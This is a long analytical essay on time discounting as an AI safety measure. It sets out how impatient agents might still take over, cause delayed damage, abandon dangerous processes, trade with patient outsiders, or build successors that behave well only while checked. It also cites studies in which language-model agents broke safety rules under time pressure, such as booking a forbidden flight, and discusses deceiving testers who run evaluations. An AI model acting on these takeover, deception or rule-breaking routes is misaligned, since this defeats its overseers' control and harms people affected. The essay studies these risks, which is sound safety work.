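The discounted total is finite for any discount rate r above 0, because a sphere expanding at constant speed grows only as the cube of time, whereas exponential growth can outweigh discounting, as it did for the agent that kept improving itself. Half of the total comes from matter that the agent reaches within a time of about 2.7/r, or 3.9 half-lives.

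Tarsney (2019), in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, uses a similar calculation to ask how much people should care about the distant future. He assumes that civilisation will spread between the stars at a constant speed, and that each year has the same chance of an event that cancels the effect of what people do today. This chance acts as an exponential discount, which eventually outweighs the cubic growth. In his model, each settled star keeps producing value for as long as civilisation lasts. If matter in the simpler model also keeps producing reward, at a rate of ρ per unit of volume, the discounted total becomes 8πρv³/r⁴, and half of it arrives by about 3.7/r, or 5.3 half-lives.

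A discounted total can be finite but still huge if the discounting is slow. Tarsney gives the example of protons, which many physicists think decay with a half-life of at least about 10^30 years. If they do, their decay discounts the value of every project that depends on matter, but too slowly to make a practical difference to plans for the next billion years.

Even an impatient agent could reach a long way if it could travel fast enough. At the speed of light, an agent with a half-life of one day gets half of its discounted total from matter within nearly four light-days, a distance more than twenty times that from the Sun to Neptune. The journal version of Tarsney's paper, *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, gives some more practical speeds. The Voyager 1 spacecraft is leaving the solar system at about 0.000057 times the speed of light, and the Breakthrough Starshot project aims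 to send very small probes towards nearby stars at about 0.2 times the speed of light. For the simple model in which matter pays once, the distances that account for half the total are:

| Speed | Half-life of one second | Half-life of one day |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.2 million km | 100 billion km |
| Breakthrough Starshot | 230,000 km | 20 billion km |
| Voyager 1 | 66 km | 5.7 million km |

With a one-day half-life and a craft like Voyager 1, the agent gets only about fifteen times as far as the Moon. The craft's slow speed keeps this distance short, since the same discount rate would allow the agent to go more than 17,000 times further at the speed of light. If an equally impatient agent invented a faster craft, its reach would grow in proportion to the craft's speed. Doubling the speed would multiply the volume of space it could reach by eight, as would doubling the half-life.

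On Earth, distance is an even weaker restraint. The agent could travel the length of the planet's diameter in about twelve minutes at Voyager 1's speed, and if it acts through computer networks, it can send instructions to the other side of the world in a fraction of a second. Distance therefore doesn't confine an agent with a half-life of one day to one building or country. If it leaves most of the world alone, it is because taking control of things and using them takes too long.

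The distance that accounts for half the total isn't a border at which the agent stops. If it can expand for free, it will keep going, because matter further away is still worth something. If it has to pay in advance for an expedition that will bring in G times its cost, the expedition is worthwhile up to a distance of

vH log₂ G.

At the speed of light, with a half-life of one day and G = 10^30, this is about 100 light-days.

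An agent that discounts only because something might destroy it has an incentive to spread out, since a local disaster would then be less likely to destroy it entirely. Tarsney mentions that settling other stars could reduce humanity's risks in this way. If spreading out cut the agent's risk to a tenth, the total in the simple model would rise a thousandfold. By contrast, an agent that discounts intrinsically would not value distant matter more just because the agent had become safer.

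### A goal that mentions only a place

A designer might try to limit an agent in space more directly, by making it care about only one room. The agent could still act outside the room to get the results it wants inside. Salib's room-cleaning AI, for example, had such a goal but might still use resources from all over the world. A patient agent that wanted to protect a vase in the room forever might try to control the surrounding city, because burglars, fires and power cuts come from outside.

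Discounting restricts the means as well as the results, because both take time. If the agent needs a rare metal for something in the room, it has to wait for the metal to travel back. If the outward and return journeys are equally fast, this halves the maximum distance at which fetching the metal is worthwhile, to (vH log₂ G)/2. G may also be small, because an agent can improve only so much in one room. A short half-life and a goal limited to one place can therefore work well together. Without the limit on place, the agent may want to affect everything it can reach quickly, and without the short half-life, it may spend centuries gathering resources elsewhere.

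Jan Kulveit has suggested penalising distant effects directly. *Jan Kulveit's Corrigibility Thoughts Distilled* explains that the penalty would depend on the mutual information between the AI and distant parts of its environment, such as an asteroid or the Earth's core. Mutual information measures how much knowing the state of one thing helps to predict the state of another. If the AI mined the asteroid, knowing everything about the AI would make it easy to predict what had happened to the asteroid, so the penalty would be high.

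Unlike discounting, such a penalty could discourage an agent from using distant resources that it could reach immediately. But the penalty would also rise if the agent only learned about the asteroid through a telescope, because its memory would then contain information about the asteroid's state. It also would not protect the people next door unless the designers counted their house as distant.

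## How can an impatient agent still do serious or lasting harm?

The time limits worked out so far apply only to results that the agent wants. Discounting doesn't limit the effects that the agent doesn't want or doesn't think about. For example, an agent with a half-life of one day that runs a chemical plant could start a leak this afternoon that goes on for decades, and its impatience would only make it care less about the leak.

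### Damage that appears later

Suppose that a task is worth 1 to the agent, and that the quickest way to do it will cause damage worth −1,000,000 after 30 half-lives. By then the agent's discounting has reduced the damage to about a billionth of its full weight:

1,000,000 × 2^(−30) ≈ 0.001.

The agent gains 1 and loses 0.001, so it goes ahead. It would also turn down most safer methods if they took longer. With a half-life of one day, it would rather cause the damage a month from now than delay finishing its work by more than about two minutes.

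The discounting that keeps the agent from attempting a slow takeover also gives it little reason to prevent harm in the distant future. An agent that won't wait 100 half-lives for an enormous reward also won't take much trouble to prevent an equally large loss 100 half-lives away. Shortening the half-life therefore makes the agent less likely to plan a distant catastrophe, but also less careful to avoid causing one by accident.

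One commenter on the half-life proposal imagined an agent that throws a brick at you because it wants to throw a brick, and doesn't care that the brick will hit your face two seconds later. The commenter conceded that a slightly longer delay would make a better example. With a half-life of one second, the agent still gives the injury a quarter of its full weight, which may be enough to stop the throw. If the agent discounts by 90% per second, it gives the injury only 1%.

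These examples assume that the damage lowers the agent's reward. If it doesn't, a patient agent will cause the damage just as readily as an impatient one.

An obvious reply is to make the penalty for damage bigger. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, calculate how much bigger. Their designer lists the unsafe states, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. Other states are not yet unsafe but make an accident unavoidable, as when the car is already going too fast to stop in time. Suppose that the accident then follows within H steps, and that the agent gets a reward of −C at every step afterwards. An optimal agent in their deterministic model always avoids the danger if

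C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, the penalty per step has to exceed these amounts:

| Discount factor γ | Accident within 10 steps | Accident within 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| 0.8 | 8.3 | about 70,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,023 | about 10^15 |

In experiments with simulated robots, Thomas and colleagues used γ = 0.99 and looked ten steps ahead. A modest penalty is enough with those settings.

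Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a similar result for a single penalty at the moment of failure. If failure always follows within some maximum time, a finite penalty is enough to deter the agent. In theory a larger penalty does no harm, but in practice a very large one may make it harder for a learning system to explore and to calculate values accurately. The penalty they derive grows exponentially with the delay, and they warn that it can be "extremely large if the agent is short-sighted". For damage 30 half-lives away, the penalty has to be about a billion times what would deter the agent from immediate damage. If the designer underestimates the delay by ten half-lives, the penalty will be about a thousand times too small.

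Designers can avoid these huge numbers by penalising the agent before the damage appears. In *When to Ask for Help* (2022), an agent gets a reward lower than any its environment offers as soon as it enters an irreversible state, so there is no delay to discount. *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2024) uses a separate discount factor for estimating danger, so an agent could be impatient about reward and still take distant harm into account. At γ = 0.8, an accident 50 steps away has almost no weight, but a separate factor of 0.99 would give it 61% of its full weight.

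Both methods require a person or program to recognise the danger when the agent acts. That is much easier when a robot is about to fall off a table than when a new chemical will turn out to be poisonous in ten years.

### Power that comes quickly or at no cost

An agent will wait any length of time for a prize if preparing for it doesn't reduce its other rewards. Any noticeable loss of reward during preparation will deter an agent with a short half-life from slow schemes. But if a takeover needs only ten half-lives, a prize of 10^30 times the agent's ordinary reward is still worth about 10^27 times that reward, and no realistic loss would deter the agent.

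The agent may also gain power without planning to, if the actions that earn it reward also give it power. The self-improving agent described earlier had to stop earning reward while it invested, so it didn't invest if its discount rate was higher than its growth rate. A commenter on the half-life proposal pointed out that this protection disappears if the agent can gain paperclips and power at the same time without giving up much of either.

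Suppose an agent makes paperclips in proportion to the machinery it controls. Each day it can choose between two methods that make the same number of paperclips, but the second also leaves it with 5% more machinery the next day, perhaps because satisfied customers give it more machines to run. The agent prefers the second method at any γ above 0. If this could continue for a year, the agent would end with about 54 million times as much machinery without ever having to look beyond the next day.

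Now suppose the second method sacrifices a share s of the day's paperclips. The agent still prefers it if

s < 0.05γ/(1 − γ).

An agent that discounts reward with a half-life of one day (γ = 0.5 per day) will give up as much as 5% of the day's output. Even at γ = 0.1 per day, it will give up about half a percent.

Growth like this can also bring a takeover within the agent's time limit, because a more powerful agent needs less time to take over. Suppose a takeover would at first take 180 days, and each doubling of the agent's machinery halves that time. With a half-life of one day and a prize of 10^30, the agent won't wait more than about 100 days. After 12 days of growth, a takeover would take less time than that. If the prize is capped at ten times the ordinary payoff, the limit is 3.3 days, and the agent reaches it after 82 days of growth. In both cases, a designer who checked the limit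 only on the first day would have found the agent safe.

Nothing guarantees such steady growth, since machines, customers and money run out. People can also intervene. An impatient agent has less reason than a patient one to hide its growth for months to become harder to stop later, so its overseers have a better chance of noticing. They could limit the resources it may control, though they would have to do this while it was producing more every day.

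### Patient outsiders

An agent without long-term aims may still work for somebody who has them. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, raised this objection to a proposal for agents with a fixed time limit. In his example, a robot cares only about folding laundry for ten minutes. It might build a much longer-lasting AI to seize resources, and promise those resources to somebody who can help with the laundry now.

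The objection also applies to discounting. An agent that discounts reward with a half-life of one day values anything it will own in a month at about a billionth of what the same thing is worth to it today. A patient buyer can therefore get it in exchange for very little. The same is true of future influence, such as a hidden password that will open a company's systems next year. Another commenter suggested that a series of short-sighted agents might trade with one another in ways that add up to a long-term pursuit of power.

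These trades work only if the buyer can soon give the agent something it values and the agent can deliver its side soon. The agent can't be trusted to keep a promise in a month's time, when the payment will be long past. A patient outsider would therefore have to break a long project into short jobs and pay for each one promptly. Many people already employ each other this way, so the condition isn't very restrictive.

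Designers could try to control who is able to reward the agent. This is difficult if help with the agent's own task counts as a reward, since an offer of faster computers might be as tempting as money. Capping the agent's utility helps more. If ordinary work already gets it 99% of the maximum, no outsider can offer it more than the last 1%. That may still be enough to persuade the agent to do a favour that wouldn't otherwise lower its utility.

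The proposal's author accepted Wentworth's objection and added a case in which nobody has to pay. If an agent is rewarded for imitating people, and those people pursue power over many years, the agent has an immediate reason to do what they would do.

### When the past counts for more than the present

An agent that discounts from a fixed starting date will eventually want to travel back to it, as described earlier. In *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences*, Stuart Armstrong mentions a more extreme case, in which the designers carelessly let the discount weights extend into the past. If next year counts 0.9 times as much as this year, last year counts 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as much. A year a century ago counts nearly 38,000 times as much as this year, and the weight at the Big Bang has about 630 million digits.

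With those weights, the agent can start looking for a time machine immediately. Suppose it sees a 0.1% chance of being able to travel back in time and do its work in the past. A trip of about 66 years then has the same expected value as working now, and longer trips are worth more. Greater impatience makes this problem worse, because a shorter trip is enough to match the value of working now.

Armstrong told the commenter who thought 0.1% was far too high that the one person he had asked, the researcher Anders Sandberg, had given 1% as a first estimate. The size of the estimate matters little if the weights rise without limit. Another commenter objected that the agent should consider how much its next hour of research would improve the chance of success, not how valuable success would be. If the research can't change that chance, it has no value at any weight. But an agent that gives the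 Big Bang such a huge weight would still have reason to do the research unless the probability of it helping were practically zero.

Armstrong's fix, mentioned earlier, is to reset the agent's utility function regularly. At each reset, the designers either set the weight on past events to zero or make it shrink with distance into the past, as it does into the future. They also compensate the agent, in utility, for anything it loses, so that it has no reason to resist. Under the second option, work done 66 years ago would count for a thousandth as much as work now, instead of a thousand times as much. Philosophers call giving past events no weight "absolute future-bias", and *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* examines whether the structure of time could justify such preferences.

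Armstrong admits that the agent could still build other agents to invent time travel, however long that took, and have them return to the present with extra resources. The resources would arrive now, so the agent wouldn't discount them. He also suggests a cap on utility, which would reduce how much the returning agents could add. He doesn't think discounting should be used at all, and would prefer to get similar effects from facts about the world, such as how much wealth people expect to have.

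A commenter on the half-life proposal described a version that needs no time machine. The agent might adopt a policy of killing anyone who didn't make paperclips before it was switched on, so that people who foresaw this would make paperclips. This works only if people can predict the policy. The policy also wouldn't appeal to an agent that considers only what its actions cause, because killing people can't change what they did earlier.

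This seems the easiest to prevent of the routes to harm considered here. The usual discounted sum in reinforcement learning starts with the present reward and has no terms for the past, so the problem would arise only if designers added such terms.

### Haste and abandoned processes

Impatience can make an agent less careful. Suppose a finished job has a 5% chance of containing a fault that would lose the agent its whole reward, and a check would find the fault and let the agent fix it at once. If the check takes a time d and the agent's discount rate is r, the agent values the checked job at e^(−rd) times the reward and the unchecked one at 0.95 times the reward. It checks only if its half-life is more than about 13.5 times d. An hour-long check is worthwhile for an agent with a half-life of one day, but not for one with a half-life of twelve hours. If the fault would do no damage until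 30 half-lives later, neither agent would spend even a second on the check unless the damage was enormous.

Language models have taken less care under pressure, although that pressure came from the situation and not from a discount factor in the model. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents tasks that conflicted with safety rules. In one, an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by nine in the morning without using a plane. It searched the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and decided to book a flight "as an exception". When the researchers removed the signs of urgency, the agent said it could find no permitted route and refused.

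Across Jiang and Tang's tasks, GPT-4o followed 71% of the applicable rules under low pressure and 55% under high pressure, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. When it was asked to criticise its own plan first, its rule-following still fell, from 71% to 53%. Jiang and Tang count a task as successful even if the agent broke a rule to complete it, which makes the rise in success less surprising. They also combine time limits with other pressures, such as tight budgets, failing tools and pleading users, so their results don't show how much of the effect came from haste.

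*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tests time pressure separately from five other kinds, such as financial pressure and scarce resources. Each model could use a safe tool, which always returned an error, or a forbidden one, which the model had been told would cause a specific harm. As the messages applying pressure became more insistent, models chose the forbidden tool more often under every kind of pressure, and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it in 79% of cases overall. Because the safe tool never worked, the experiment shows what models do when only a harmful shortcut will finish the job. It doesn't measure how often they would take one merely to save time.

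Good behaviour at the start may not last, either. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) ran agents through 30 periods in simulated economic settings, and some that followed the rules at first began to break them as their performance targets rose.

Stopping too soon can be as dangerous as working too fast. Suppose an agent heats a vessel to make a chemical and gets its reward of 1 when the product is ready. The vessel then needs two hours of supervised cooling, or it will catch fire a day later. The agent values the fire at −10,000 and loses 0.01 at the start of each hour it stays on.

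| Half-life | Cost of staying to cool the vessel | Discounted loss from the fire | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 0.020 | 5,000 | stay and cool |
| One hour | 0.015 | 0.0006 | switch off |

Without the running cost, the second agent would stay as long as it had nothing else to do. If another task was waiting, two hours of cooling would reduce that task's value to the agent by three quarters, so it would leave the hot vessel and start the new task.

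Leaving a task can also be the safe choice. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) reports that selectively quitting makes language-model agents safer. But an agent that quits because a situation looks dangerous might refuse to heat the vessel, while one that quits because its reward has already arrived would heat the vessel first and then leave it unattended.

Designers can correct this by giving the reward only when the vessel is cool. The agent with a half-life of one hour then values the job only a quarter as much, but has a reason to finish it properly. This works only if the designers know what a safe final state looks like for each process the agent might start.

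### Would several weak safeguards be enough together?

The commenter who suggested capping the agent's utility at ten paperclips didn't expect the cap and the short half-life to be enough on their own. They also suggested that the agent should consider time travel impossible, lose reward for large side effects (an impact penalty), and look for a plan that is good enough rather than the best one (mild optimisation). They hoped the agent would be safe as long as any one of these measures worked, even though each might be unreliable.

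Combining safeguards could plausibly prevent a slow takeover. If the half-life, the cap, mild optimisation and the impact penalty would each prevent it, and each has an independent 10% chance of failing, all four fail together only once in 10,000 cases. But the short half-life increases the risk of delayed damage that the agent causes by accident. The cap doesn't help, because ordinary work can cause such damage, and mild optimisation may not help, because a plan that is good enough may still cause it. That leaves only the impact penalty, with its 10% chance of failing. The failures may also not be independent, since one mistake about how the world works could defeat several safeguards at once.

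The half-life has to be much shorter than the time the quickest takeover would need, but much longer than the agent's tasks and the checks they need. The cap has to apply to the agent's total utility. If it allows ten paperclips every day forever, the agent can still gain from power that makes its future supply more secure. A cap is also needed because no half-life reliably protects against a prize of unlimited size. The same commenter imagined an agent that sees a minute chance of creating a parallel universe with an unimaginably large number of paperclips. A cap of ten paperclips makes that chance nearly worthless to the agent.

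Mild optimisation can reduce the pressure to hurry. If the agent that would rather cause damage in a month than finish two minutes later accepts any plan worth at least 99% of the best one, it can use a safer method that takes up to about 21 minutes longer. But it has no reason to choose the safer method over the faster one, since both are good enough.

The impact penalty has to supply that reason, and how large it must be depends on when the agent receives it. If the agent receives the penalty when the damage appears, it has to be about a billion times larger to overcome 30 half-lives of discounting. If the agent receives it when it acts, a penalty of 0.01 is enough to make it accept that 21-minute delay, even without mild optimisation. But then someone has to forecast the damage, preferably not the agent, which would gain reward by overlooking it.

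The penalty should also cover only the difference the agent makes. An agent that lost reward for every accident nearby would have a reason to take control of the neighbourhood. Even with a penalty for gaining power, an agent might keep whatever the penalty measures constant while becoming more powerful in other ways.

The commenter doubted there would be much reason to switch on such an agent, since designers who understood it well enough to trust the combination might learn little by running it. Under the half-life proposal, developers would use a prototype to test an AI before making it more patient. Those tests would have to last longer than the agent's horizon, because a week of good behaviour can't rule out damage that takes a month to appear.

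## Can a chosen discount rate be trained into an agent, and would it last?

Every calculation so far assumes that the agent has the discount rate its designer chose, and keeps it. But the designer has to train that preference into the agent, and it has to last as the agent ages, rewrites parts of itself and builds other systems to work for it.

### Plans that survive the passage of time

With exponential discounting, each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the same factor, γ. Suppose an agent can choose between 10 points at time 10 and 15 points at time 12. It prefers to wait if 15γ² is greater than 10, which requires γ to be above about 0.82. This condition doesn't depend on when the agent makes the comparison, so an agent that plans at time 0 to wait will still want to wait at time 10.

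In its simplest form, hyperbolic discounting instead gives a reward after a delay t the weight 1/(1 + t). Economists often use it to explain why people change their minds.

| Time of judgement | 10 points at time 10 | 15 points at time 12 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.15 | wait |
| 7 | 2.5 | 2.5 | tie |
| 10 | 10 | 5 | take the 10 |

The agent plans to wait, but after time 7 it prefers the smaller reward, although it has learned nothing new.

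The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that an agent that always gives the same weight to the same delay is time-consistent only if it discounts exponentially. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) extended this to agents whose weights change as they age. At each step, such an agent has a list of weights, one for each future date. It is time-consistent exactly when each later list is the first list multiplied by a constant. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change which plan is best, but if one date gains weight relative to another, the agent will change its mind about some pair of rewards on those dates.

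An agent that counts every reward before a fixed date equally, and ignores all later rewards, passes this test. An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead, like the N-step planner described earlier as a stricter alternative to discounting, fails it because its window moves as time passes.

Lattimore and Hutter give an example in which a moving window, a strict limit on how far ahead an agent looks, stops the agent from ever finishing. The agent can finish at any step, and finishing at step n gives a reward of n/(n + 1), so it gets 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. If it counts only rewards from the current step and the next one, finishing at the next step always looks better than finishing now, so it keeps putting off finishing and never receives any reward. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 finishes at the third step.

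An agent that knows it is inconsistent can do better by predicting its own later choices as it would another player's. Suppose its rule is to finish only at even-numbered steps. At step 1 it waits, because it predicts that it will finish at step 2 and collect 2/3. At step 2 it finishes, because it predicts that it would wait at step 3, and any later reward falls outside the window. But finishing only at odd-numbered steps is an equally stable rule, and it earns the agent only 1/2. Lattimore and Hutter consider this ambiguity another reason to use time-consistent discounting.

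Small departures from consistency matter much less. Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent loses little by changing its plans if its weights change only slightly from step to step. Rounding errors in γ therefore do little harm, and so does ignoring rewards too distant to count for much.

### What an inconsistent agent might turn into

At time 0, the hyperbolic agent can foresee that it will give up the 15 points. To prevent this, it would accept an immediate loss of about 0.24 points, the difference between the two values in the first row of the table. One way to prevent it is to rewrite its own preferences.

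Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, work out how the agent would rewrite its own discounting. After the rewrite, it would give a reward t steps ahead the weight 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of steps since the rewrite. At time 10, the rewards due at times 10 and 12 then have weights of 1/11 and 1/13, the same as at time 0, so the agent waits for the later one.

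The rewritten agent also becomes more patient over time. When m steps have passed since the rewrite, a reward delayed by 1 + m steps has half the weight of an immediate one. That delay is one step at the moment of the rewrite, but 101 steps when m is 100. A designer who tested the agent only just after the rewrite would think it very impatient.

A comment on the blog post *against discount rates* describes an agent with a moving window, which gives full weight to benefits in the next year, half weight to those in the following 99 years and none to anything later. If the agent could rewrite itself, it would replace "now" in this rule with the date of the rewrite. It would then have a fixed deadline, 100 years away at first and closer every year.

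An exponential discounter has no such reason to rewrite itself, because its later self will rank the remaining options just as it does now. But Miller and Yampolskiy warn against assuming that a rational AI will discount exponentially. Economists call an agent rational if it ranks its options coherently and chooses the best one, and a hyperbolic discounter does this at every moment. Most ways of discounting are inconsistent over time, and Miller and Yampolskiy think an AI's preferences would almost certainly be inconsistent too if they emerged unpredictably from its code.

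People also can't count on such an AI to correct itself straight away. Miller and Yampolskiy list six reasons why it might not:

- Its creators may have prevented it from changing its preferences.
- It may not want to make the change.
- It may prefer to constrain its later self in other ways, for example by leaving it with less intelligence, fewer resources or worse information.
- It may wait until people no longer control it, so as not to reveal what it can do.
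- It may be in such a hurry to gather resources that even a few nanoseconds of rewriting cost too much.
- The new rule depends on how much time has passed, and in relativity that depends on how fast the agent has travelled and how close it has been to large masses.

They urge programmers who can choose an AI's preferences to choose time-consistent ones.

A safety designer has a second reason to want exponential discounting. The limit of about 100 half-lives on an agent's takeover plans depends on how fast exponential weights shrink. An agent that instead gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + t) still halves the weight after one day, but it would wait almost 10^30 days for a prize worth 10^30 times its ordinary payoff. The limit then grows in proportion to the prize instead of its logarithm, which makes it too long to protect anyone.

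### Would an impatient agent build impatient successors?

An exponential discounter has no reason to change its own discount rate, but it may not care whether its successors share it. Suppose an agent with a half-life of one hour earns 1 point an hour and is about to hand its work to a successor that will do it equally well for a day, then pursue plans that earn the original agent nothing. The agent values everything it would lose after the first day at less than a ten-millionth of a point. That is less than it earns in a thousandth of a second, so it would not stop work for even that long to find a better successor.

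An agent with a half-life of one year would wait up to about nine years for a successor that kept working. So a patient agent has a strong reason to pass on its preferences, while an impatient one has almost none beyond the first few half-lives. Salib expects AIs that could improve themselves to be cautious, but impatience may weaken that caution. An agent with a half-life of one hour has little reason to worry about a more capable successor that would turn against it only after a month.

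The impatient agent would reject a patient successor that spent its first week studying or building factories, because the agent would lose reward immediately. But a patient successor that expected its maker to check might start with ordinary work and turn to its own projects later. If each system in a line of successors builds the next, each one has to satisfy its maker for only a few hours.

Designers could penalise an agent as soon as it builds a successor with a longer half-life than its own, so that the agent would not discount the penalty for delay. But someone would first have to measure the successor's half-life.

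### Small errors that grow

An agent that makes small mistakes can unintentionally lose its original goals. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that a perfectly rational agent loses nothing by being able to rewrite itself. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020), Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak asked whether this also holds for an agent that falls slightly short of perfect rationality. At each step, their agent chooses both an action and the policy it will follow at the next step. Its expected discounted reward, measured from the start, is at most ε below the best possible.

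An agent can meet this condition and still do very badly later. A loss of δ at step t counts for only γ^(t−1)δ at the start, so the condition allows any loss up to ε/γ^(t−1). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the agent also can't lose more than 1/(1 − γ), the most it could ever earn from that point on. The largest expected loss at step t is therefore

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

Suppose that ε is 1% of the most the agent could earn. The guarantee becomes worthless after log₂ 100, or about 6.6, half-lives:

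| Discount factor γ | Half-life | Steps until the agent could lose everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 steps | about 460 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 steps | about 44 |
| 0.5 | 1 step | about 7 |

Deterioration can therefore be faster at a lower γ. After seven half-lives, the agent could even have adopted the policy of a much more patient agent without violating the condition.

This rate of deterioration is a worst case. Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can rewrite itself without limit and that nobody can correct it. They also note that an agent that cares only about discounted reward has no reason to mind the deterioration. It matters to people who wanted good results for longer and gave the agent a low γ for some other reason, such as making its planning easier to compute.

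The deterioration comes from imperfect choices, not from impatience alone. Tětek and colleagues also study agents that discount more heavily than their designers would like but always choose the best plan by their own standards. Such an agent may perform poorly from the start, but being able to rewrite itself doesn't make it worse over time.

### The γ in the training code and the preference in the agent

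The theorems about self-modification assume that discounting is part of what the agent wants, but the γ in an agent's training code is only weak evidence of what it wants.

Suppose engineers train an agent with a half-life of five steps, or a γ of about 0.87, on tasks in which no reward takes more than ten steps to arrive. The result might be an exponential discounter with that half-life. It might also be a hyperbolic discounter that gives a reward after t steps the weight 1/(1 + t/5):

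| Delay | Exponential weight | Hyperbolic weight |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 steps | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 500 steps | about 10^−30 | 0.01 |

These two agents would make the same choices in most of the training tasks. After training, one would ignore almost any prize 500 steps away, while the other would give up its ordinary payoff for such a prize if it were just over a hundred times as large. A third agent that doesn't discount at all would behave like the other two in training if the tasks never involved a choice between a small early reward and a larger late one.

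Testers can offer the agent choices between a reward now and a larger one later. If it gives up 1 point now for 3 points in five steps, but not for 1.5 points, it values a point five steps away at between one third and two thirds of a point now. Testers can infer little from this about how it values rewards 500 steps away. To measure that, they have to offer rewards 500 steps away, and the agent has to believe that the rewards will arrive.

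Testers could also tempt the agent to misbehave. Suppose it can steal enough material for 10 paperclips now, or behave well and perhaps take over the world next week. An agent with a half-life of one hour gives reward next week a weight of about 10^−51, so it steals the material and reveals that its goals are bad. But if it refuses, the testers can't tell whether it has good goals, is more patient than they intended, or has realised that this is a test.

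### Can training make a capable agent short-sighted?

Some AI alignment researchers doubt that an agent can easily be both very capable and very short-sighted. An agent that plans well for the next hour has to understand how actions lead to results, and the same skill lets it plan for the next year. Nobody knows how to train a system to think about the long term without also making it care about the long term. These researchers think such agents are possible, but that training is unlikely to produce one.

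The other side replies that an agent's reasoning ability is separate from its preferences. An agent could understand how to make a hundred paperclips a minute from now and still prefer one paperclip now.

These positions are compatible, because the reply shows that such an agent could exist, while the doubt is about whether training would produce it. A third position is that a rational agent will come to discount at whatever rate fits its circumstances, such as the rate of interest or the rate at which paperclips rust. That would be instrumental discounting, which gives the agent no reason to adopt or abandon an intrinsic preference for early paperclips.

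*Open Problems with Myopia*, a post on an AI safety forum, distinguishes rewarding short-sighted behaviour during training from producing a system that thinks short-sightedly. Its test case is a button that gives the agent 1 point in this episode but takes 10 points from the next one. An agent with γ = 0 that cares only about its own episode should press it.

The post gives several reasons why even this agent might not press the button. If the agents in successive episodes all reason alike, each may conclude that if it presses, the one before it did too. It then expects a total of −9 if it presses and 0 if it doesn't. In a different setup, where the button takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that is unsure what step it has reached will not press if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000. Training may also have taught the agent to dislike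 pressing buttons, a short-sighted goal that makes it look from the outside as if it cares about later episodes.

The worry behind the example is deception, in which an AI behaves well now to gain something later. The first two cases show how an agent might deceive people without having any long-term goal, even if it never gives up reward now for reward later and so seems to have no reason to. As a possible remedy, *Open Problems with Myopia* suggests building agents that can't reason in these ways, though a commenter thinks this would be about as hard as giving them good goals.

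Commenters also disagree about how far training can help. One argues that standard training methods already push reward-seeking agents to choose immediate gains over later ones, if they face such choices during training. Another thinks that making agents short-sighted by rewarding short-sighted behaviour is probably extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, until people better understand what kinds of agents training tends to produce. The first commenter seems right about situations that resemble the training tasks, but a takeover would be very different, and nobody could safely include a real one in training.

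### Planners and game-playing agents

In some older experiments, researchers wrote the discount function directly into an agent. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017) used AIXIjs, a program that simulates simple versions of agents related to AIXI. The agent knew exactly how its environment worked and planned by sampling possible futures. At each step it could take 4 points immediately, or start on a path that gave no points until the sixth step and then gave 1,000.

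With γ at 0.4 or below, the agent always took the 4 points and collected 792 over 200 steps. With γ at 0.6 or above, it always took the longer path and collected 33,000. At 0.5 it switched between the two. At every value of γ, it acted consistently with its previous plan.

Lamont and colleagues also tried hyperbolic discounting. In one setting, with the weight 1/(1 + 1.8t), the agent planned at every step to take the small reward once more and then go for the large one. It never went for the large one, and all 200 of its actions went against the plan it had made one step earlier.

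A third agent weighted each date by the time since the agent's start, raised to the power −1.01. This weighting is time-consistent, but it makes the agent more patient with age, much like the hyperbolic agent that rewrote itself. The third agent took the small reward for about a hundred steps, then began to collect the large one, and ended with 15,412 points.

None of these agents could switch itself off. Nobody trained them to be patient or impatient either, so the results confirm how a discounting planner behaves but don't show that training would produce one.

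Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports experiments in which agents did learn by trial and error. The agents moved around a grid in SafeLife, a test environment where they could create, remove or accidentally damage patterns of living cells. In one task, they had to reach an exit without disturbing fragile patterns along the way. The experimenters varied both γ and the penalty for side effects. They expected a higher γ to help agents find distant exits, but it had only a weak effect on a score that combined reward, speed and side effects. The penalty had a much larger effect, although no setting reliably taught the agents to avoid the fragile patterns.

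For a different task, creating new patterns, the experimenters had chosen a γ of 0.97, which gives a half-life of about 23 steps. Agents that were still exploring usually destroyed their new patterns by accident. With γ close to 1, that later loss would have cancelled the earlier gain, and the agents wouldn't have created anything. The lower γ gave the later loss less weight, so the agents still created patterns. The report doesn't describe any test of whether an agent would switch itself off.

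### Language models trained to answer sooner

Most training of language models counts each token of an answer as one step. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, that developers commonly set γ to 1 because every answer has a limited length. A model trained this way gets the same reward for a correct answer after 200 tokens as after 2,000.

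*Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) suggests that reasoning models may need discounting, because some write at great length even when asked for the sum of 2 and 3. It proposes pairing discount factors (γ) with different instructions, such as "Work as quickly as possible" for a low γ and "Take as much time as needed" for a high one. Anyone who could write the instructions for a model trained this way could make it act more patiently.

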